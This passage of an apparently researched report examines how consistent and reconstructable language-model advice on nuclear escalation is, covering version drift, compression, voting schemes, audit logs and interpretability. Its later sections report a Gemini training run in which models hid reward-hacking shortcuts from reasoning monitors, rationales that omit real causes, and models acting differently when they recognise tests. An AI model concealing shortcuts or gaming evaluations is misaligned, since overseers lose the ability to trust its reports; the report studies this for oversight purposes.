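The resemblance is an impression drawn from two different games, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline doesn't fit it. With only three families and such broad descriptions, some parallels would be easy to find. A general style can also persist while particular recommendations change a lot, as Guo's rankings and verdicts show.

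To measure that change directly, an evaluator can send a fixed set of questions to both versions. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for managing deployed models, defines drift as the share of requests on which consecutive versions give different outcomes:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$. The framework treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect those requests, because an update may also improve the answers.

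As with rewordings, disagreement between versions can stay almost the same even when the rate of nuclear advice changes a great deal, so the evaluator should also compare the rates. The disagreement should be measured against a baseline, because two runs of an unchanged version can disagree. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore recommends first comparing two samples from the unchanged model to find out how much apparent drift is noise.

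Kaplan also found that a test can miss drift entirely. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model answered questions about self-interest and oversight much like a model trained on good advice alone. When he switched off its reasoning, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. He induced this drift on purpose in a small model, so it may not resemble drift from an ordinary update. But a ministry that tests a new version with full reasoning, then shortens the reasoning to save time in a crisis, would be using a setting it never tested.

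### Changes behind an unchanged name

In the best-known case of a model changing under the same product name, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. On another arithmetic task, 68 per cent of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions. As Kaplan notes, the same study found that repeated runs of the same version gave different answers only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time, so random sampling explains little of the difference between versions.

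The June version of GPT-4 skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for and called almost every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the test numbers were prime. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but the cause makes little difference to someone relying on the answers. Developers could still request either version by its date, so the model changed without notice only for people who used the product name.

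Two years later, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusional ideas in August and October 2025. In August, the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as flattery, as helpful ones. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name had not changed. Other researchers had collected the August data, so differences in procedure could have contributed, but GPT-4o hardly changed in the same comparison. The study also found that GPT-4o urged users to seek help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the programming interface that evaluators normally use, so a ministry would need to test the product its officials will use.

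Most drift is probably less dramatic. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score political measures repeatedly over several weeks. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the scores that Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus gave the presidential actions had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. That was still less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points separating them from other models' scores on the same day.

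### What a fixed version guarantees

The usual protection is to request a fixed version by its full identifier. Anthropic promises in its documentation, quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But the study found changes under one such identifier between June and August 2026. When asked for light reasoning, the model went from reasoning in 59 per cent of runs to reasoning in none, and it began to refuse two questions about veterinary medicine. The weights may well have stayed the same while other software in the service changed, but customers have no way to check.

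Other reports of silent changes offer weaker evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) got opposite results from a dated GPT-4o version in May and June 2026 and concluded that only a silent update could explain it. But the effect it measured was exactly zero in all eight June runs, which could also mean the test software was faulty. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, which ordinary random sampling could explain.

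The nuclear benchmark has a related weakness, because several of its model identifiers carry no date. Jensen and colleagues ran their tests between 1 July and 15 October 2026. If a company changed one of those models during that period, some of its five supposedly identical runs could have come from different weights. They also reached six of the eight models through outside hosting companies, which may use different software or numerical precision than the developer does. They rightly limit their findings to the versions and vendors they tested.

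A fixed identifier is also useful only while the company offers that version. A ministry would need a retirement date and a notice period in its contract, or its own copy of the weights.

### Compressing a model to fit field hardware

A military force that holds a model's weights may have to compress them to run the model on a laptop or in a vehicle, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, but four bits can represent only 16, so compression rounds every weight and in effect creates a new version of the model.

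*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models at three levels of precision on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. Three larger models graded the answers against checklists written by military lawyers. Decision quality is scored from 0 to 1, and legal compliance is the share of legal constraints that the model's advice met.

| Model | Quality at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Legal compliance at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
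|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22, 0.18, 0.12 | 35%, 23.5%, 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19, 0.18, 0.15 | 38.5%, 27%, 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17, 0.15, 0.10 | 31%, 19%, 7.5% |

Compliance fell by more than half in every model, proportionally much more than quality did. It dropped by about 12 percentage points at each step in Li and colleagues' figures, although they describe a sudden collapse at four bits.

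These models already gave poor advice before they were compressed. The researchers did not compress the six large models in the same study, which met between 76 and 92 per cent of the constraints. None of the scenarios involved giving nuclear advice, and the study did not measure whether answers varied between runs. But the results show that approval of a full-precision model should not automatically extend to its compressed copy.

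### How much of a version's life testing would use

The Air Force rules for nuclear critical software require recertification after any change. A similar rule for models that give advice would require testing every new version. The five Opus versions of 2026 came out over about seven months, an average of 53 days apart. The nuclear benchmark's access period lasted 106 days. If testing took that long, two newer versions would be out by the time the first had been tested, and a ministry that insisted on using only the latest version would never have an approved one.

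In a retest, reviewing the answers takes longer than generating them. Each model in the benchmark gave about 47,600 answers, which a service handling ten prompts at once, at 30 seconds each, would produce in under two days. People then have to read the answers that changed and decide whether the changes are acceptable. They can't safely limit the retest to the answers most likely to get worse, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to identify those in advance.

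The ministry could instead skip versions. If it tests every $k$th release, releases come every $R$ days and testing takes $T$ days, it has to keep each approved version in use until the next one passes, which happens

$$kR + T$$

days after the older version's release. With $R = 53$ and $T = 106$, testing every fourth version would keep the evaluators busy half the time. Each approved version would enter service when it was 106 days old and serve for 212 days. Testing would therefore use up a third of its life, and the developer would have to keep it available and unchanged for at least 318 days.

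## Methods for reducing the variation

A ministry that keeps one model version and runs it deterministically can recreate any single answer, but it still doesn't know whether another seed or a slightly different prompt would have changed the advice. Several remedies address this, and the easiest is to agree on the prompt's wording in advance.

### Standard prompt templates

A template is a prompt with fixed text and blanks for the facts. If every official uses the same template to ask the depot question, they all send the same system prompt, persona, language and list of options. Their writing habits can then affect only what they write in the blanks.

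Marines already use templates for less sensitive work. Semper Admin, a project run by US Marines, publishes a manual of 100 prompts, each with a version number. Most are for paperwork such as award citations and travel claims, but ten concern operational planning, including risk assessments and statements of a commander's intent. The manual excludes classified information, so it cannot be used for nuclear planning.

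Variation can return because users fill in the blanks in their own words, may add a persona, and are told to revise the prompt if they score the output below 7 out of 10. For the depot question, one officer might write "missiles hit a storage site" and another might write "an attack on China's nuclear forces". An official who keeps revising the prompt until the memo looks right may end up with the advice they already favoured.

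Someone also has to choose the fixed text, and Jensen and colleagues leave the question of how organisations should standardise prompts to future research. A slanted sentence in a template affects every memo produced with it. Using a single template also removes a warning sign, because differently worded prompts might have produced memos that contradicted each other.

Testing may not identify a best wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade texts such as chatbot replies, using five wordings of each grading instruction. People who compared the wordings largely agreed that they set the same task. On an agreement scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha, the models' grades scored 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but 0.40 on one average and 0.24 on another when the wording changed. All five wordings matched human ratings about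 equally well overall, and the best match varied between tasks. Someone writing a template for nuclear advice may also have to choose between wordings that look equally good on average but give different answers in particular cases.

### Majority voting over repeated runs

A template does nothing about the random word draws. To reduce their effect, the software can send the prompt many times and report the recommendation that most runs give. Suppose each run recommends either a nuclear threat, with probability $p$, or a conventional one. For an odd number of runs $n$, the chance that the majority recommends the nuclear threat is

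$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs reduces sampling noise, except when the model is evenly split. If a model recommends one of two options in 40 per cent of runs, two officials who each ask once will get different advice 48 per cent of the time. If each takes the majority answer from 25 runs, this falls to 26 per cent.

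Taking a majority vote over repeated runs also magnifies the effect of wording. Suppose that replacing "struck" with "hit" raises the rate at which a model recommends the nuclear threat from 40 to 60 per cent. For an official who asks once, the chance of getting that recommendation rises by 20 percentage points. For one who uses the 25-run vote, it rises by 70 points, from 15 to 85 per cent. With more runs, the majority would almost always favour the conventional threat with "struck" and the nuclear threat with "hit".

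*When Stability Fails* (2026) had models rank genes from the same table of results under two similar prompts. For some models, the two lists barely overlapped, even though each prompt gave highly stable results when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so this was not a pure paraphrase test.

Closer choices need more runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 11 runs were enough for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95 per cent of the time. For the model with a 40 per cent nuclear rate, it would take between 65 and 70 runs for the majority to match the model's usual answer that reliably. Yagubyan also tried a second template with the same meaning, which changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each of those majorities came from only 20 runs, so some of the changes may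 be noise.

With more than two options, the recommendation can also depend on the voting rule. Imagine that 25 per cent of runs on the depot question recommend no escalation, 20 per cent a conventional threat, 20 per cent conventional force and 35 per cent a nuclear threat. If the software reports the most common option, it will recommend the nuclear threat, although 65 per cent of runs recommend a non-nuclear option. If it first picks the most common tier, it will choose the conventional tier, because the two conventional options together account for 40 per cent of runs. The ministry would have to settle on a rule before the crisis, because anyone choosing it after seeing the results could pick the rule that gives the advice they want.

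### Voting across wordings and languages

Voting over repeated runs of one wording magnifies that wording's quirks, so the software could use a different wording for each run. If half the available wordings recommend a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, a run with a randomly picked wording recommends one 30 per cent of the time. A majority of 25 such runs recommends it only 2 per cent of the time. This works because both kinds of wording recommend the threat less than half the time. If the rates were 40 and 60 per cent, the average would be 50, and the vote would be equally likely to go either way.

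Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested voting over several wordings on a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different wordings 71 per cent of the time, whereas two votes, each over ten wordings, agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Part of that rise may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten from Liu's 20 wordings share five on average. In a second task, rating the truth of political claims, the wording hardly affected how close the models came to the right rating on average, but they chose exactly the right one only about 30 per cent of the time. Liu warns that voting can reinforce errors like these.

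Subasic and colleagues found that a vote over five wordings matched human ratings better than the default wording did. The gain was largest when they dropped every case without a majority. On one dataset, dropping those cases raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.62, while keeping them and averaging the scores raised it only to 0.51. For tasks with more than two possible answers, 41 per cent of cases had no majority. Discarding such cases is an option for a researcher grading chatbots but not for a government in a crisis, which probably needs advice most in those cases.

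Different prompts to one model also tend to fail on the same questions. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) found that two prompts both failed on about 40 per cent of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. A majority vote usually did better than one prompt, but it was not reliable for every set of prompts.

Nobody seems to have tested voting across languages on military advice. The launch rates in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* give some idea of what would happen. In the balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in at least 90 per cent of runs in English, French and Portuguese, but in only 17 per cent in Japanese. With one run in each language, at least three of the four runs would recommend a launch about 84 per cent of the time. The vote would usually overrule the Japanese answer, and the official might never learn that it was different.

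### Panels of different models

A ministry could instead put the question to several companies' models and hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the models' errors is $\bar\phi$, a panel of $k$ models is worth

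$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent voters. Adding models barely helps, because at that correlation the figure can never exceed $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. Across three sets of questions, the panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. When all nine models agreed on the first set, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent voters of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

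Picking models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each err 10 per cent of the time, they err together 4.2 per cent of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3 per cent when it is 0.26. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports these as the average correlations within and across model families respectively, using one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. With that method, pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method shared acceptance rose slightly. The models'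 accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need an answer key, which is useful because nuclear advice has none. The evaluator presents a claim and its opposite separately, for example that a second strike on the depot is more likely than not, and that it isn't. If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

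Any voting rule also fails when every model is wrong, because it can only choose among the answers the models gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them missed the same 5.2 per cent of problems on a mathematics test. Similarly, when models advise on the Taiwan Strait crisis, voting cannot select the option of withdrawing the damaged destroyer if none of them suggests it.

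Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. All these tests used questions with accepted answers. Models differ enough in how often they recommend nuclear options that the choice of panel members could decide the vote.

### Instructions and settings that lower escalation

Some remedies try to change what the model recommends. Elbaum and Panter tested two in their 2025 wargames with the small model Mistral-7B. They either lowered the temperature or added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. One addition summarised research on how adversaries misread military moves. Two others asked the model to write private thoughts, one about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary and the other about de-escalation. They ran each treatment ten times.

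| Treatment | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts on balancing risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear actions. The original prompt produced only about six across its ten games, so a few unusual games could account for much of the difference.

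Lowering the temperature reduced the spread of scores as well as the average. At temperature 1.0, scores ranged from about 1 to 12, and at 0.01 from about 1 to 5. Some of this narrowing would follow from the lower average alone, because violent actions count so heavily that removing a few sharply lowers the highest scores. The research summary is better evidence of a separate effect on spread, because it cut the average by only 8 per cent while the range shrank from almost 12 points to 7. But a range depends entirely on the highest and lowest scores, and ten games are too few to measure it well.

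Two games can also reach the same score through different actions, so similar totals don't mean similar advice. Elbaum and Panter did not test whether the model made the same choice when given the same prompt again, or whether the effect remained when the added instruction was reworded.

Lowering the temperature will not always reduce escalation. If a nuclear threat is already the model's most likely answer, a lower setting will usually produce it more often. The de-escalation instruction shifts the answers in a known direction, but it does so by telling the model what to think about. That suits a ministry that has decided it wants cautious advice, but a ministry that wants the model's best judgment would be getting its own preference back. Elbaum and Panter say that not all escalation is undesirable, but they did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their objectives. They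 conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature, but results from one small model in one game are weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Further training on doctrine

A developer could instead train the model further on military doctrine, so that the guidance is in its weights. Elbaum and Panter mention this only as future work, along with having the model look up relevant documents before it answers. No published test seems to show whether training on doctrine makes nuclear advice more consistent. In 2024, Scale AI announced one such model, Defense Llama, which it described as purpose-built for American national security, but the nuclear benchmark that the company helped to write did not include it.

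Such training might make a model more repeatable by concentrating probability on the answer that best fits the doctrine. It would not necessarily make the model robust, because that answer could still depend on which passage of doctrine the prompt's wording makes most prominent. Governments also keep their doctrine deliberately vague about when they would use nuclear weapons, so the texts may not settle a case like the depot question. A researcher could test the effect of the training by giving a model the same scenarios and paraphrases before and after it, and measuring the average and the spread of the answers separately.

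### Showing the disagreement to the user

A vote discards information that an official could use. If 14 of 20 runs recommend a conventional threat and 6 recommend a nuclear one, the software can report that split and include a rationale from each side. This shows the official that the choice is close, although it does not make the model more consistent.

For free text, the software first has to work out which answers agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual method. The software collects several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the $k$ answers falls in group $c$, the version in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) is

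$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The score is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 1 when no two do. Ten answers that split seven to three between two meanings score about 0.27. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this kind of grouping by meaning fails on whole paragraphs, so the software should probably compare only the sentence that states the recommendation.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has a semantic entropy of 0. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception. It scored 0.58 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them confidently.

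Agreement between runs can mislead even on questions that are merely hard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from models that had answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77 per cent of cases, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer, and 48 per cent of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and its majority answer was wrong in 36 per cent of those cases. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but agreement between their runs would still not show which answers were wrong.

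Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56 per cent of them. A template that fixes the order would hide this and make the advice look more certain than it is. Checking the answer with another company's model may not reveal the error either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when chance would produce about five.

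A display that reads "20 of 20 runs agree" could do harm if an official mistakes it for agreement among 20 advisers or for proof that the model never answers differently.

### Consistent nuclear recommendations

Jensen and colleagues conclude that "stable answers are not inherently safe". In their benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Claude never recommended nuclear use, though its answers varied much more between runs. If Gemini recommends nuclear use in most of its runs on a prompt, taking a majority vote will make that recommendation even more consistent.

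## Reconstructing and explaining a past recommendation

If a government acts on a model's recommendation, someone may later have to find out why the model gave it. For example, a minister might ask the depot question and follow the model's advice to threaten nuclear force, and the crisis might end badly. A commission of inquiry could question the minister and the staff, but questioning the model would be much less useful because its weights hold no trace of the exchange. If the commission asked why it recommended a nuclear threat, the model would write a new text that might sound like a recollection but wouldn't be one. The commission would therefore depend on what the ministry kept.

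### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent American case shows how much an investigation can reconstruct. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, whose familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary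 intelligence.

Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had supplied its contents, and called off the operation. This account comes from four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

The officials traced the claim to its source and established that it was wrong, which was enough to stop the boarding but does not explain why the chatbot made the mistake. It could have misread the manifest, confused the ship with one in another source, or invented the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual word for made-up output, but this describes the result, not the cause. Each possible cause needs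 a different remedy, and an investigator could tell them apart only with the analyst's prompt, the documents the chatbot used and its original answer. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive identifies the chatbot or mentions whether anyone kept those records.

The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable. But CNN found that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. An investigator may therefore find a detailed log in one office and none in another. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before.

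Someone can check a ship's cargo, but the commission investigating the depot advice has no such fact to compare the recommendation with, so it needs the record even more.

### What the ministry must keep

The commission would need everything that could have affected the answer and everything that affected how the minister used it. Much of this is unavailable to customers of a closed commercial service, where the company does not release the model's weights.

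| Item | Customer of a closed service | Ministry running its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Only an identifier, sometimes without a date | Yes |
| Full prompt | Its own text, but not necessarily instructions the company adds | Yes |
| Documents the model looked up | Yes if the ministry's software did the search, perhaps only links if the service did | Yes |
| Results from tools, such as a database or calculator | Yes for the ministry's own tools | Yes |
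| Settings | The values it sent, not always the values the service used | Yes |
| Random seed | Only where the service accepts one, and without a guarantee | Yes |
| Software and hardware | No | Yes |
| Written reasoning before the answer | Often only a summary, or nothing | Yes |
| What the user saw and did | Yes | Yes |

The right-hand column shows what a ministry could keep if it planned ahead. Even then, it could easily lose the documents the model read. If the model read a web page about the strike and the publisher corrected it an hour later, a link in the log leads to the corrected version, so the software has to save a copy of the page as the model received it.

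Default settings cause a similar problem. Google Cloud lets customers of Gemini 3.1 Pro choose a low, medium or high level of thinking, and uses high by default. If the ministry didn't choose a level, a log of only what it sent would not show which one was used, and the commission would have to find out what the default was on the day of the crisis.

Some Gemini models also attach thought signatures to their answers. These are encrypted records of the model's earlier reasoning, which the customer can store but not read. The customer has to send them back when continuing certain exchanges, and the service returns an error if a required signature is missing. A ministry that saved only the readable text might therefore be unable to rerun a long exchange.

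The minister's side of the exchange is the easiest part to record, and also easy to forget. The commission needs to know whether the screen showed one recommendation or a count of 25, and whether anyone discarded earlier answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 24.5 per cent of runs, as in the temperature example, an official who wants that advice and is willing to ask up to five times will get it with probability

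$$1 - (1-0.245)^5 \approx 75\%.$$

The final memo would look exactly like one that the model produced on the first attempt.

Someone who discards answers might also edit the log. A standard protection is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If $r_t$ is entry number $t$ and $H$ is the function that computes the fingerprint, each one also includes the fingerprint before it:

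$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t).$$

Changing entry 12 then changes its fingerprint and those of all later entries. If the ministry regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body, the commission can detect the change. The commission cannot detect a run that nobody logged, so logging has to happen automatically, in software that the official cannot bypass.

A good record is useful even when nobody can say which answer was right. The software in Epstein's wargame experiment logged every ruling along with its inputs, its reasoning and the judge's confidence. Epstein could therefore return to a published exercise, replace the judge and check which conclusions still held. One of the published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed with most of the replacement judges.

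### Why a replay is not an explanation

A complete record contains every item in the table. In an exact replay, someone loads the recorded weights and inputs and gets the same memo, word for word. An explanation has to go further and identify what made the model recommend a nuclear threat instead of something else.

A ministry with its own copy of the model, deterministic software and the seed can replay the run exactly. A customer of a closed service probably can't, but if the same model version is still available, the commission can send the recorded prompt many times. If 60 of 200 runs recommend a nuclear threat, the true rate is probably between 24 and 37 per cent, so the minister received advice that the model gives fairly often but not usually. An exact replay can't be used to estimate this rate because it produces the same memo every time.

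The replay confirms that the record is complete and that nobody altered the memo, but it only repeats the calculation. When the false missile warnings of 1980 recurred, engineers were able to trace them to a chip that was putting the wrong digits into messages. A language model that recommends a nuclear threat may have no faulty part, and its calculation consists of billions of multiplications that have no obvious meaning individually. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website for the company's research on the subject, acknowledges that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally.

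The commission can still experiment. It might delete the sentence about a second strike within twelve hours, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the recommendation changes, it is tempting to conclude that the sentence caused the advice, but this can be misleading. In the earlier example of a fixed seed, the software added a random number to each option's score and picked the highest total:

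| Option | Original total | Total after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten conventional force | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 |
| Threaten nuclear force | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

Here the deletion raises the score of the conventional threat by half a point, and the recommendation switches. The commission could truthfully report that the memo would have been different without the sentence. But across all possible seeds, the deletion lowers the chance of a nuclear recommendation only from 24.5 to 17 per cent. The random draw influenced the minister's memo at least as much as the sentence did. To measure the effect of a sentence, the commission has to run the prompt with and without it, using many seeds.

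Deleting one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the twelve-hour warning and the attack on the warhead store would each be enough to produce the nuclear recommendation, removing either one changes nothing, and neither appears to matter. The commission would have to remove both to see their effect. A prompt with 20 separable facts has $2^{20}$ possible combinations, just over a million, and each would need many runs, so investigators can test only the combinations they think of.

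Even thorough experiments show which parts of the prompt mattered, but not how they affected the recommendation. If changing "China" to "North Korea" makes the model recommend the nuclear option more often, the model may be applying North Korean doctrine, or it may associate the name with nuclear threats. A commission would judge these two explanations very differently.

### Whether the written reasoning is true

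The reasoning that a model wrote before its answer is the obvious place to look for an explanation. Researchers call it faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. A memo would be unfaithful if it justified a nuclear threat by the danger of a second strike when the model was really responding to a sentence in the prompt saying that some decision makers wanted to make the threat.

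Researchers can check this with existing experiments. In the nuclear benchmark, the strategic-strike framing raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by about half, so at least a third of the nuclear answers in that version depended on the sentences it added. If the model's rationales were faithful, at least a third of those given for nuclear answers should refer to something in these sentences. A much lower share would mean that many rationales leave out a real cause.

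Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a good grade by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

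Those percentages understate the change, because the total number of shortcuts probably rose too. If it rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned increased from about 11 to

$$126 \times 0.364 \approx 46.$$

Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that the model was improving.

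This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But in a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa used the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A defence ministry could create the same problem by asking a developer to train alarming language out of a model's rationales, because the memos might become calmer without any change in the recommendations.

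Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when asked to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any other current model. A preview version of the same model gave the most consistent escalation advice in the nuclear benchmark. This ability weakens the argument that the model's reasoning must be honest because it could not have written it otherwise, though it doesn't show that the model distorts its reasoning in ordinary use.

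*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military doctrine, found that some models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify an action. A military lawyer can easily expose this kind of false rationale by looking up the rule, but it is much harder to show that a real rule, correctly cited, played no part in the decision. The test also found that models were better at picking out the facts of a scenario than at weighing competing values, which is the part of the rationale a commission would care about most.

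Human advisers also give reasons that don't match their motives, sometimes without realising it. But an inquiry can compare an adviser's testimony with diaries, emails and colleagues' memories, which existed independently of the advice. For a model, the closest equivalent to this evidence is a measurement of what happened inside it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity means. When the model processes the depot question, each layer of the calculation produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas such as danger or deception, or they train another model to describe the patterns in words.

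Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work with nearer-term benefits. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitors for its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had earlier described a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with researchers moving towards tasks that let them test whether a method works on today's models.

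These tools could give the commission leads. An exact replay regenerates the model's internal activity along with the memo, so an analyst could examine the point where the model chose the nuclear threat. If a tool describes a pattern in that activity as a fear of looking weak, the analyst can suppress the pattern and run the model again. If doing so consistently changed the recommendation over many seeds, that would be better evidence of what led to the original recommendation than the model's own rationale, though it would concern only one of a great many patterns in the calculation. The analyst also needs the weights, so a customer of a closed service would have to ask the company to do the work and trust its findings, even though the company might share the blame for the advice.

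### When a model recognises a test

The commission will probably also ask why testing before the crisis did not reveal the problem. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. The nuclear benchmark's prompts are easy to recognise because they are short and tidy and end with a list of options, unlike the information a ministry receives in a real crisis.

A small calculation shows how misleading the results could be. Assume that a model recommends a nuclear threat 5 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of test prompts, the evaluator will measure a rate of

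$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 8\%.$$

If the model treats only one in ten real requests as a test, the rate in use will be 18.5 per cent, more than twice as high. Repeating the test doesn't help, because every run has the same bias.

The error could also go the other way. A model that treats a prompt as a game may escalate more freely, since nobody gets hurt in a game and the goal is to win. Because wargames imitate crises, a model might mistake a real crisis for an exercise. The minister's staff would see nothing unusual unless the mistake appeared in reasoning they could read.

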